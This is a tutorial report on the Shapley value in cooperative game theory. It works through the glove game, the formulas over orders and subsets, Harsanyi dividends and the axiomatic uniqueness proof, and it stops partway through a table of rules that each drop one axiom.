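# The Shapley value: definition, formulas over orders and subsets, and estimation by sampling

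## Coalitional games and the problem of dividing a joint gain

The Shapley value is a method for dividing what a group of people can earn together, according to how much each person adds to what the others could earn. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which people's decisions affect one another. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1953. Krell's *The Work*, a set of short summaries of Shapley's papers, mentions later applications to aircraft landing fees, the costs of the Tennessee Valley Authority and stockholders' control over a corporation.

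Non-cooperative game theory studies individuals who choose their own moves, and whose agreements hold only if keeping them is in each party's self-interest. Cooperative game theory, which includes the Shapley value, studies groups. *Coalitional games with transferable utility* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) starts from the assumption that any set of players can form a coalition and sign a binding agreement that brings in a certain profit. The remaining problem is how to divide that profit among the players.

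### Players, coalitions and worth

A coalitional game with transferable payoffs consists of a set N of n players and a function v, called the characteristic function. Any subset S of the players is a coalition, and s is its size. N itself is the grand coalition. For each coalition S, v gives a single number v(S), called the worth of S, which is the total amount its members can obtain by themselves. The empty coalition is worth nothing, so v(∅) = 0. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham write the game as the pair (N, v) in their game theory course slides, *Coalitional Game Theory*.

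"Transferable" means that the members of a coalition may split its worth however they like. This requires payoffs in something like money, which can pass from any player to any other at a rate of one to one (Serrano 2007, *Cooperative Games*). According to Kalai (2007, *Games in Coalitional Form*), the description is accurate when each player's satisfaction is the sum of their money and whatever they get from the other prizes, and everyone has enough money to make the payments. An extra dollar must therefore add as much to a rich player's satisfaction as to a poor player's.

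The worth of a coalition can be a cost saving instead of a profit. Kalai's first example concerns three municipalities, E, W and S, that need water purification plants. Building alone would cost them 20, 30 and 50 million dollars, respectively. A joint plant would cost 40 million for E and W, 60 million for E and S, 80 million for W and S, and 80 million for all three. Let the worth of a coalition be what its members save by building together. E and W save 20 + 30 − 40 = 10 million, E and S also save 10 million, W and S save nothing, and all three together save 100 − 80 = 20 million. Each municipality alone saves nothing. Dividing the cost of the common plant then amounts to dividing a saving of 20 million dollars.

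### The glove game

This report's running example comes from a market that Shapley described in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). Some traders start with one right glove each and others with one left glove each. They may swap, buy or sell gloves. At the end, each matched pair brings in one dollar and an unmatched glove brings in nothing. A coalition's worth in dollars is therefore the number of pairs it can make, which is the smaller of its numbers of right and left gloves.

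In the glove game proper there are three players. Players 1 and 2 each hold a right glove, and player 3 holds a left glove. Three players form eight coalitions, if the empty one counts, and these are their worths:

| Coalition | Gloves | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | 0 |
| {1} | one right | 0 |
| {2} | one right | 0 |
| {3} | one left | 0 |
| {1, 2} | two right | 0 |
| {1, 3} | one right, one left | 1 |
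| {2, 3} | one right, one left | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | two right, one left | 1 |

Shapley had studied similar markets earlier, in *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game* (1958), where the two groups of traders could equally be buyers and sellers. Traders in different groups need each other, while those in the same group are perfect substitutes and compete to trade. Likewise, player 3 in the three-player game cannot earn anything without a partner, and the other two players compete to be that partner.

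When player i joins a coalition S that does not include him, its worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is his marginal contribution to S. Player 1 adds 1 when he joins player 3, because together they can make a pair. He adds nothing when he joins player 2, who has the same kind of glove, or when he joins players 2 and 3, who already have a pair. Player 3 adds 1 to {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, and nothing to the empty coalition. A player's marginal contribution therefore depends on which coalition he joins, and this causes most of the difficulty in what follows.

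A game is superadditive if any two coalitions S and T with no common member are worth at least as much together as apart, that is, v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). A game is simple if every coalition is worth 1 or 0, so that each coalition either "wins outright or is completely impotent" (Shapley 1954, *Simple Games*). The glove game is both superadditive and simple.

Jackson and colleagues justify superadditivity by supposing that coalitions can always work without getting in each other's way. If they can, no division of the players into separate groups earns more in total than the grand coalition, which is why theorists usually assume that the grand coalition forms and ask how to divide its worth. Simple games can model voting, as in Kalai's example of a parliament where a bill needs 50 votes and three parties have 12, 38 and 49. Any two parties can pass a bill together and no party can do so by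 itself, so the party with 12 votes is as strong as the party with 49. This follows from the coalitions' worths alone, without any rule for dividing the gain.

### What the worths leave out

Reducing a situation to a list of worths discards much of it, and Serrano describes this loss in stages. A full description of a game is a tree of moves, with the timing of each move and what each player knows when making it. A coarser description keeps only each player's available strategies and the resulting payoffs. The characteristic function drops the strategies too. It specifies what each coalition can get but not how its members would get it, coordinate, or come to agree.

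In the 1958 paper, Shapley remarked on how much the cooperative approach leaves out. Because players can form coalitions freely, most formal bargaining moves become superfluous, and because they can make any side payment they like, the details of prices and of who pays whom drop out too. He saw this as a division of labor, with bids, concessions and counter-proposals left to non-cooperative theory.

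The worths themselves may be wrong, depending on how they account for what outsiders could do. In his 1967 paper, Shapley defined v(S) as the amount that S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. This causes no trouble in the glove game, where player 2 cannot stop players 1 and 3 from making their pair. But suppose outsiders could wreck a coalition's business at ruinous cost to themselves. The coalition's worth would then be very low, although nobody would sensibly carry out the threat. Shapley therefore required that the worst threats against a coalition cost the threateners very little. Where they cost a lot, he recommended a modified characteristic function due to the economist John Harsanyi, which takes the cost of threats into account.

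A coalition's earnings may also depend on how the outsiders group themselves. Two firms that merge will earn one amount if their rivals compete with each other and a different amount if the rivals also merge, so no single number v(S) exists. For such cases, Kalai points to partition games, introduced by Lucas and Thrall in 1963, in which a coalition's possibilities depend on how all the players are grouped. He adds that the literature on these games is not highly developed. This report treats the Shapley value only for games where one number per coalition is enough.

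### Why paying each player his contribution fails

The obvious way to divide a joint gain is to give each player i what the group would lose without him, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). This is his last-in contribution, meaning his marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other players.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, use a simple example to show why players cannot always be paid what they add by joining last. Suppose that only the full group earns anything, so v(N) = 1 and every other coalition is worth 0, as with a safe whose n locks need keys held by n different people. Each player adds 1 by joining last, so paying everyone that contribution would take n, but there is only 1 to divide.

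The towns run into the same difficulty. W and S save nothing without E, so E's last-in contribution is the full 20 million. For W and for S it is 20 − 10 = 10 million. The three contributions add up to 40 million dollars, but the total saving is only 20 million.

Scaling the claims down to fit the joint gain would work, if imperfectly, for the safe and the towns. In Kalai's parliament, any two parties already win without the third, so every last-in contribution is 0 and no scaling can make the claims add up to 1. The rule can therefore assign too much or too little in total, depending on whether the players are indispensable or replaceable.

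In the glove game, the claims happen to add up to exactly the joint gain. Player 3's last-in contribution is 1, while players 1 and 2 contribute nothing, since the others can still make a pair without either one of them. But this division is hard to accept as a measure of what each player brings, because player 3 needs a right glove as badly as the others need his left one, and players 1 and 2 could reduce his earnings to zero if they agreed to withhold their gloves. Shapley made a related point in 1967 about larger markets with one more right glove than left. If two holders of right gloves withdrew, with or without compensation, left gloves would become the more plentiful kind. Fewer pairs would be made, but he thought the threat credible enough to raise the price of right gloves.

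Economists do use last-in contributions to set pay in the theory of competitive wages, and an example in the same 1967 paper shows why this works. A landlord owns a cornfield, and n − 1 peasants own only their labor. Under pure competition, each peasant earns what the last laborer adds to the crop, and the landlord keeps the rest. The payments add up to the whole crop only because the landlord's pay follows a different rule. His own last-in contribution is the entire crop, since the peasants have no land without him, so paying him that amount would leave nothing for wages.

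Paying each player what they could earn alone is no better. In the glove game, the safe, the parliament and the water plant, each player alone is worth 0, so this rule would distribute none of the gain.

If the players arrive one at a time and each receives their marginal contribution to those already present, the payments always add up to the total gain. But the payments can depend on the order of arrival, and the eight worths give no reason to prefer one order over another. If the glove players arrive in the order 1, 3, 2, player 3 completes the pair and collects the dollar. If they arrive in the order 3, 1, 2, player 1 collects it.

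### Shapley's question

In the abstract of his 1951 memorandum, *Notes on the N-Person Game — II*, Shapley sets out to deduce a "value" for the essential n-person game, rather than starting from fairness or division. A game is essential if some coalition can gain more than its members could gain separately. According to Krell, a table in the memorandum shows that he first worked out the value to each player of a three-person game with a constant total payoff, then moved to three-person games without that restriction.

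Shapley gave his reason at the start of the published version, *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Game theory assumes that players can put a number on every prospect that might result from a play. He argued that these prospects should include "the prospect of having to play a game". Suppose that, before the glove market opens, player 1 offers to sell his place in it. The buyer would get a right glove, one competitor and one possible partner. He must decide what the place is worth before he knows whether he will end up with a good part of the dollar or a useless glove. As long as the theory could not assign a value to such a game, Shapley wrote, it could handle only fairly simple situations, in which games do not depend on other games.

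*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, founded game theory. Its theory could evaluate inessential games, where cooperation gains nothing and each player's prospect is what he can get alone. It could not do the same for essential games, where cooperation produces a gain to divide. Shapley wanted one number per player for all of these games. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the result an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, meaning one made before play begins.

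Shapley built on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory up to the point where they introduce characteristic functions, and he listed three assumptions he inherited from it. The first is that utility, the measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone, is objective and transferable, so players' gains can be compared and passed from one player to another. The second is that games are cooperative. The third is that, given the first two, the characteristic function represents a game adequately.

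The assumption that the value depends only on the characteristic function has the most content, though it is easy to overlook. Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, points out that the 1951 memorandum stated it as a separate axiom. Later writers made it part of the definition and forgot that it was an assumption. It requires two situations with the same worths to have the same values, however little else they share. For example, an inventor might hold a patent that either of two manufacturers could turn into a profit of 1. This game has the same eight worths as the glove game, with the inventor as player 3, so each player must have the same value as the matching player in the glove game. Anyone who thinks the two situations call for different answers rejects this assumption.

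Shapley proposed that the value of a game to a player is the average amount the player adds to the joint gain of the players who arrived earlier, when they all arrive one by one and every order of arrival is equally likely.

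## The two formulas and why they agree

### Averaging over orders

To turn Shapley's proposal into a formula, fix a player i and an order of arrival, and let P be the set of players who arrive before i. His marginal contribution in that order is v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P). Since n players can arrive in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 different orders, his Shapley value is

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum has one term for each order. In 1967 Shapley wrote the same quantity as an expected value, E[v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], where P is random because the order is.

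The glove game, in which player 3 holds the only left glove, has six orders. Whoever completes the first pair adds 1.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the pair | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Player 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
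| 3, 2, 1 | Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley value | | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Lim (2022), in *Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards*, calculates the values without the table. The holder of the left glove adds nothing if he arrives first, which happens in 2 of the 6 orders, and adds 1 in the other 4, so his value is 2/3. The other two players are interchangeable, so they share the remaining 1/3 equally.

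Last-in contributions gave player 3 the whole dollar. Averaging over orders gives him two thirds of it, because in a third of the orders he arrives first and contributes nothing. Player 1 earns something only in the order 3, 1, 2, where he joins player 3 before player 2 does.

Shapley also calculated the value for glove markets of other sizes. With r right gloves and a single left one, the left-glove holder arrives first with probability 1/(r + 1), so his value is r/(r + 1) and the right-glove holders split the rest. With three right gloves, each right-glove holder gets about 0.083, and with eight, each gets about 0.014.

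For markets with more left gloves, he looked at who arrives last. Suppose right gloves outnumber left ones. If the last player holds a right glove, he adds nothing, and the others have divided the gains of a market with one right glove fewer. If he holds a left glove, he completes a pair and takes that dollar himself, and the others have divided the gains of a market with one left glove fewer. Write Φ(r, ℓ) for what the r right-glove holders get in total when there are ℓ left gloves. Then

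Φ(r, ℓ) = [r/(r + ℓ)] Φ(r − 1, ℓ) + [ℓ/(r + ℓ)] Φ(r, ℓ − 1).

Suppose a market has three right gloves and two left. With two of each, the sides split two dollars evenly, so the right gloves' total is Φ(2, 2) = 1. With three right gloves and one left, Φ(3, 1) = 1/4. So Φ(3, 2) = 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.7, which gives each right glove about 0.233 and each left glove 0.65. Under pure competition the right gloves would sell for nothing, since there is one too many of them. Shapley noted that the value gives the more numerous side some bargaining power, though only a little unless the two sides are nearly equal in number.

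### Every order pays out the whole gain

Each row of the glove table adds up to 1, which is what the three players can earn together. This holds in every game. Suppose the players arrive in the order a, b, c, …, z. Their contributions are

v({a}) − v(∅), then v({a, b}) − v({a}), then v({a, b, c}) − v({a, b}),

and so on until z brings the coalition up to N. Each worth except the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to v(N) − v(∅) = v(N). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If all n! orders pay out v(N), so does their average, and the Shapley values therefore sum to v(N). *Privilege Scores* (2025) writes out this proof line by line.

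The argument needs only v(∅) = 0, not superadditivity or equally likely orders. In the glove game, always using the order 3, 1, 2 would still hand out exactly one dollar, but all of it would go to player 1 and none to player 2, who holds an identical glove. Making the orders equally likely removes this favoritism. According to *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (Wei and Wei, 2025), Robert Weber showed in 1988 that the Shapley value is the only value based on random orders that always treats interchangeable players alike.

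The averaging is easier to see in a game with less regular numbers. In an example from lecture notes on the Shapley value posted at Paris-Dauphine University, each player earns nothing alone, players 1 and 2 earn 90 together, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120.

| Order of arrival | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
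| Player 1 adds | 0 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 45 |
| Player 2 adds | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Player 3 adds | 30 | 80 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Every column adds up to 120. Player 1 gets from 0 to 90 depending on when he arrives, and each player gets nothing in the two orders where he arrives first. In this game, every player gets the most by arriving second, because the third player to arrive adds less to a pair than the second adds to a single player.

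### From orders to coalitions

Player 1 adds 50 in the order 2, 3, 1 and in the order 3, 2, 1. The two amounts must be equal because he joins the same two players both times, and their worth does not depend on which of them came first. The sum over orders therefore contains many repeated terms, and *Computing Shapley values in the plane* (2018) gives this as the reason authors often rewrite it as a sum over coalitions.

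To do so, we count the repetitions. For a coalition S of s players that does not include i, this is the number of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

- The members of S fill the first s places, in any of s! arrangements.
- Player i takes the next place.
- The other n − s − 1 players fill the places after him, in any of (n − s − 1)! arrangements.

So S comes just before i in s!(n − s − 1)! orders. Every order has exactly one set of players ahead of i, so collecting the orders by that set counts each of them once. The contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) then appears s!(n − s − 1)! times in the sum over orders, and dividing by n! gives

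φ_i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not include i, with the empty coalition among them. This is the formula most textbooks print. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, set it beside the formula over orders and connect the two by the same count. The step regroups terms and uses no property of v, so the formulas agree for every game, including games where some worths are negative or cooperation does harm.

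In the glove game n = 3, and the weights for coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 are

0! × 2!/3! = 1/3, 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6 and 2! × 0!/3! = 1/3.

Here is player 3's calculation:

| Coalition he joins | Orders in which he joins it | Weight | He adds | Weight × addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 3, 1, 2 and 3, 2, 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| {2} | 2, 3, 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| {1, 2} | 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

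The last column sums to 2/3, as before. Player 1 adds something only when he joins {3}, a coalition of size 1, so his value is 1/6, and player 2's is the same. The sum over subsets has four terms instead of the six in the sum over orders. With ten players, it has 512 terms instead of 3,628,800, although the number still doubles with each additional player.

The formula over coalitions also gives a direct comparison between two players i and j. Subtract φ_j from φ_i and pair up the coalitions that differ only in which of the two they contain. Everything cancels except

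φ_i − φ_j = Σ [s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})],

with the sum over coalitions S that include neither of them. Wei and Wei list this identity among the few exact relations between the values of different players in a general game. For players 3 and 1 of the glove game, S can be empty or {2}, and both cases have weight 1/2. Alone, neither player earns anything. Alongside player 2, player 3 makes a pair and player 1 does not. The difference is therefore 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which is indeed 2/3 − 1/6. The identity also settles at once that interchangeable players get equal values, since every term is then zero.

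The subset formula also appears with different factorials. In Sobolev's article for the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, the weight is (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! and the contribution is v(S) − v(S∖{i}). The sum there runs over the coalitions that include i, so s counts i too. Replacing s by s + 1 in these weights gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight for coalitions without i. Both versions are correct, but the weights from one can't be used with the coalitions from the other.

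### How much each coalition counts

The factorials hide a simple pattern. The number of coalitions of size s that one can form from the n − 1 players other than i is the binomial coefficient

C(n − 1, s) = (n − 1)!/[s!(n − s − 1)!].

Since n! = n × (n − 1)!, the weight of each such coalition is

s!(n − s − 1)!/n! = (1/n) × 1/C(n − 1, s).

*Local Shapley* (2026) derives the identity from a two-step random choice of coalition. First choose a size from 0 to n − 1, with each size equally likely, and then choose a coalition of that size from the players other than i, with each coalition equally likely. Player i's Shapley value is the average amount i adds to a coalition chosen this way.

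In a random order, player i is equally likely to be in any position, so the set of players ahead of him is equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1. For each size, all sets of that many other players are equally likely.

We can therefore compute φ_i by averaging player i's contributions to the coalitions of each size, then averaging the n results. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) arranges its calculation this way, with an outer sum over sizes and an inner sum over the coalitions of one size. In the game with a joint gain of 120, player 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition, (90 + 80)/2 = 85 on average to a single player, and 50 to the other two together. His value is (0 + 85 + 50)/3 = 45.

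Each coalition size has the same total weight, 1/n, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. Only one coalition has size 0 and only one has size n − 1, so the empty coalition and the coalition of all the other players each have weight 1/n. Coalitions of the sizes in between have less weight because there are more of them. With eleven players, there are 252 ways to choose five of the other ten, so each group of five has weight 1/2,772, compared with 1/11 for the empty coalition.

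A player's Shapley value includes the amounts he would get under the two rules that failed as ways of dividing a joint gain. One is what he could earn alone, which is his contribution to the empty coalition. The other is his last-in contribution, which is what he adds to everybody else. Each has weight 1/n, so together they make up two thirds of the total weight in a game of three players and 2 percent in a game of a hundred.

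The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players, without the Shapley weights. *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) describes the Shapley value as a more sophisticated variant of the same idea, that payoffs should reflect marginal contributions. But the two can give quite different answers, and the Banzhaf values do not generally sum to v(N). In the glove game, player 3 adds 1 to three of the four coalitions he can join, and players 1 and 2 each add 1 to one of four. Their Banzhaf values are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 5/4 of a dollar when there is only one to share. For the safe whose n locks need n different keys, the Banzhaf values sum to too little when n is greater than 2. Each key-holder adds 1 only to the coalition of all the others, so he gets 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Ten key-holders would get about 0.02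 in total, whereas their Shapley values are 1/10 each and sum to 1.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ because they give coalition sizes different probabilities. For the Banzhaf value, every subset of the other players is equally likely, as if a fair coin decided whether each one joined. With 100 other players, the coalition then has between 40 and 60 members about 96 percent of the time. In a random order, which gives the Shapley value, all 101 sizes are equally likely, so the coalition falls in that range only 21 times in 101. A player whose contribution matters mainly in small coalitions, or mainly when joining at the very end, can therefore have a Shapley value far from their Banzhaf value. Coin tosses can also produce the Shapley value if all the coins share a chance of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is the idea behind the integral form that Guillermo Owen published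 in 1972.

### Splitting dividends

A third way of writing the value starts from what each coalition creates beyond what its smaller groups already account for. This extra amount is the coalition's dividend, Δ(S), also called its synergy. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) defines it step by step, from small coalitions to large ones. The dividend of a single player is his own worth. The dividend of a pair is its worth minus the dividends of its two members, and in general

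Δ(S) = v(S) − the sum of Δ(T) over all smaller coalitions T contained in S.

Moving the sum to the other side shows that a coalition's worth is the total of its own dividend and the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it.

In the glove game, each player alone has dividend 0. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} each have dividend 1, and {1, 2} has dividend 0. The dividend of all three players together is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. It is negative because the dividends of the pairs add up to two dollars, but the group has only one left glove and can earn only one dollar, so the full group's dividend subtracts the extra dollar.

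The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

φ_i = Σ Δ(S)/s, with the sum over all coalitions S that include i.

Player 3 belongs to both productive pairs and to the group of three, so he gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Player 1 belongs to one productive pair and to the group of three, so he gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

This agrees with the average over orders. When player i joins the players P who came before him, the worth of the coalition rises from the sum of the dividends inside P to the sum of those inside P ∪ {i}. He therefore collects the dividend of every coalition that he completes by arriving last among its members. In the order 3, 1, 2, player 1 completes {1, 3} and collects 1. Player 2 then completes {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} and collects 1 − 1 = 0, as in the table of orders. In a random order, each of the s members of a coalition S is equally likely to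 arrive last, so each collects the dividend Δ(S) with probability 1/s, which averages to Δ(S)/s over all orders.

In the game with a joint gain of 120, the pairs have dividends 90, 80 and 70, which add up to 240. The coalition of all three players therefore has dividend 120 − 240 = −120. Player 1 gets 45 + 40 − 40 = 45, player 2 gets 45 + 35 − 40 = 40, and player 3 gets 40 + 35 − 40 = 35.

The players' Shapley values also sum to v(N). *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) shows this by noting that the s members of a coalition each receive 1/s of its dividend, so together they receive all of it, and that the dividends of all coalitions sum to v(N).

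Dividends go back to John Harsanyi. According to *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023), he proved in 1959 that every game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a unique weight, and these weights are the dividends. A unanimity game is worth 1 to every coalition that contains a fixed set T of players and 0 to all others. The glove game is the unanimity game for {1, 3}, plus the one for {2, 3}, minus the one for {1, 2, 3}. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) derives the equal split from this decomposition by assuming that each player's share in a sum of games is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

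Splitting each dividend equally is not the only way to distribute the whole gain. *Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of divisions, called the Harsanyi set, in which the members of each coalition may split its dividend in any nonnegative proportions and outsiders get none of it. If player 3 took the whole of every dividend in the glove game, he would get 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the others nothing. This is also the outcome under last-in contributions. The division produced by a single order of arrival belongs to the family too, since it gives each dividend to the coalition member who arrives last. The equal split favors no member of a coalition over another, whatever the dividend is.

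### One owner and k workers

Suppose an owner has a workshop and k workers have only their labor. A coalition that includes the owner earns a profit of p for each worker in it, and a coalition without the owner earns nothing. The game has n = k + 1 players, and v(N) = kp.

We start with the formula over orders. A worker adds p if the owner is already there when he arrives, and nothing otherwise. The owner arrives before a given worker in exactly half of all orders, so each worker's value is p/2. The owner adds p for every worker already there when he arrives. That number is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to k, so its average is k/2 and the owner's value is kp/2.

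Dividends give the same result with even less work. Each pair of the owner and one worker has a dividend of p. Larger groups that include the owner earn only the sum of these pairs' dividends, so their own dividends are 0. Single players and groups of only workers also have dividends of 0. The owner gets half of each of the k pair dividends, or kp/2, and each worker gets half of one, or p/2. If players instead received their last-in contributions, each worker would get p and the owner would get kp. The total would be twice the profit, because each pair's gain would be credited in full to both the owner and the worker.

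The three municipalities that want to build a joint water plant are playing this game, with E as the owner, W and S as the workers, and p equal to 10 million dollars. E's share of the saving is therefore 10 million, and W and S get 5 million each. Each municipality pays what it would have spent alone minus its share, so E pays 10 million, W pays 25 million and S pays 45 million, which together cover the plant's cost of 80 million.

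Workers need not all add the same amount. For the landlord and his n − 1 peasants, Shapley let the crop be any increasing function f(l) of the number l of laborers. The landlord is equally likely to arrive in each of the n positions, and in position k he adds f(k − 1), the crop that the peasants already present can grow on his land. His value is the average of f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1), and the peasants split the rest of the crop equally. If f(l) = pl, this is the game of the owner and his workers. If there are two peasants and the second adds nothing to the crop, this is the glove game, with the land in place of the left glove. Then f takes the values 0, 1 and 1, and the landlord gets (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

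Shapley pointed out that the competitive wage, which is what the last laborer adds, may be higher or lower than the value, depending on the shape of f. If every laborer adds p, the wage is p, which is twice each laborer's value and leaves the owner with nothing. In the glove game the last laborer adds nothing, so the wage is 0, while each of the two laborers has a value of 1/6.

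## The axioms and the proof that only one rule satisfies them

The average over orders of arrival is one of many rules that hand out the whole gain. In his 1953 paper, Shapley argued for it by listing a few conditions, called axioms, that a value ought to meet and proving that this average is the only rule that meets them all.

### The four axioms

For a fixed set N of players, a rule φ assigns a number φ_i(v) to each player i in every game v on N. Basteck and Huettner (2023) state the axioms in their modern form in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*.

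- Efficiency: the payoffs φ_1(v), …, φ_n(v) sum to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φ_i(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w) for any two games v and w, where v + w is the game in which each coalition S is worth v(S) + w(S).

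In the glove game, efficiency means the three payoffs add up to one dollar, and symmetry means players 1 and 2, who hold the same kind of glove, get the same amount. Nobody is a null player, but a fourth person with no gloves would be one and would get nothing. The name "efficiency" is a little loose because, as Serrano points out, sharing out v(N) would not be efficient in the economist's sense if the players could earn more by splitting into separate groups.

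Additivity is the only axiom that compares different games. Suppose the three glove traders also run a bakery, and neither business affects the other. Each trader's payoff from both businesses together must then equal his payoff from the gloves plus his payoff from the bakery. Narahari's lecture notes (2012) give a probabilistic version. A cricket team plays one game if it wins the toss and another if it loses, and each player's value before the toss must be the average of his values after it, weighted by the chances of winning and losing the toss. This version suits Shapley's original purpose of assigning a number to the prospect of playing a game.

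### Shapley's original three

Shapley used three axioms. One was additivity. Another was symmetry, which requires that if we relabel the players, the payoffs move with the labels. The third concerned carriers, where a carrier is a coalition T that contains every player who contributes to any coalition, so that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S. The members of any carrier T must together receive v(T). Sobolev's encyclopedia article calls this axiom "efficiency", but the axiom also requires null players to receive zero.

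The carrier axiom implies efficiency because N is always a carrier, so all the payoffs sum to v(N). It also implies the null player axiom. If player i is null, then N∖{i} is a carrier too, and its members receive v(N∖{i}), which equals v(N) because i adds nothing, so φ_i = 0. Conversely, efficiency and the null player axiom together imply the carrier axiom. Everyone outside a carrier T is null and gets 0, so the members of T receive all of v(N), which equals v(T).

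Relabeling also gives the modern symmetry axiom. If i and j are interchangeable, swapping their names leaves every worth unchanged, so the payoffs must also stay the same, which requires φ_i = φ_j. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, notes that Shapley's relabeling axiom is stronger than the modern one. For example, a rule could treat interchangeable players alike and still favor player 1 in every game where nobody is interchangeable with him. The modern axiom is still enough for the theorem, because a rule that also satisfies the other three axioms cannot favor a player in this way.

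### The average over orders satisfies all four

We already know from the previous section that the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, because the payments in every order add up to v(N), and symmetry, because the formula for the difference between two players' values gives 0 when the players are interchangeable.

A null player adds 0 in every order and therefore averages 0.

Additivity holds because a player's marginal contribution in v + w is his contribution in v plus his contribution in w, order by order.

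### Why no other rule does

Now let φ be any rule that satisfies the four axioms. The proof shows that φ has no freedom left in any game.

It starts from the fact that every game is a sum of unanimity games, with its dividends as weights. Write u_T for the unanimity game of a non-empty set T, worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to the rest. Then

v = Σ Δ(T) u_T, with the sum over all non-empty coalitions T.

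On any coalition S, the right-hand side adds up the dividends of all coalitions inside S, which is v(S).

Next, consider a single term c·u_T, where c is any number, positive or negative, and T has t members.

1. A player outside T never affects whether a coalition contains T. He is null, so he gets 0.
2. Take two players i and j inside T. A coalition that contains only one of them cannot contain T, so it is worth 0 whichever of the two it has. They are interchangeable, so they get the same amount.
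3. The payoffs sum to c, by efficiency. The t members of T share this equally, so each gets c/t.

By additivity, each player's payoff in v is the sum of his payoffs in the separate terms. Player i must therefore receive the sum of Δ(T)/t over all coalitions T that include him, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The average over orders does satisfy them, so this sum is the Shapley value.

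| Term | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_{1,3} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u_{2,3} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −u_{1,2,3} | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Glove game | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Many authors consider only superadditive games, and −u_{1,2,3} is not superadditive, because three single players are worth 0 apart and −1 together. The proof still works if we move negative terms to the other side of the equation. The glove game plus u_{1,2,3} equals u_{1,3} plus u_{2,3}, and all four games are superadditive. By additivity, player 1's payoff in the glove game plus 1/3 equals 1/2 + 0, so his payoff is again 1/6.

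Driessen calls additivity the most essential axiom in this proof, since the other three settle only the unanimity games. Additivity is assumed for every game on N, but the proof needs less. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that to fix the value of one game v, we need the axioms only for games that we can build by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, which are the games left when some of the players lose all influence. In the glove game, removing player 2's influence leaves u_{1,3}, and removing player 1's leaves u_{2,3}. Adding these two and subtracting the glove game gives u_{1,2,3}. So every game in the table above can be built from the glove game and its subgames.

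### Dropping one axiom at a time

Each axiom is necessary, because for each one there is a rule that fails it and satisfies the other three. Here are the payoffs under those rules in the glove game.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the order 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Equal division | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Null player |
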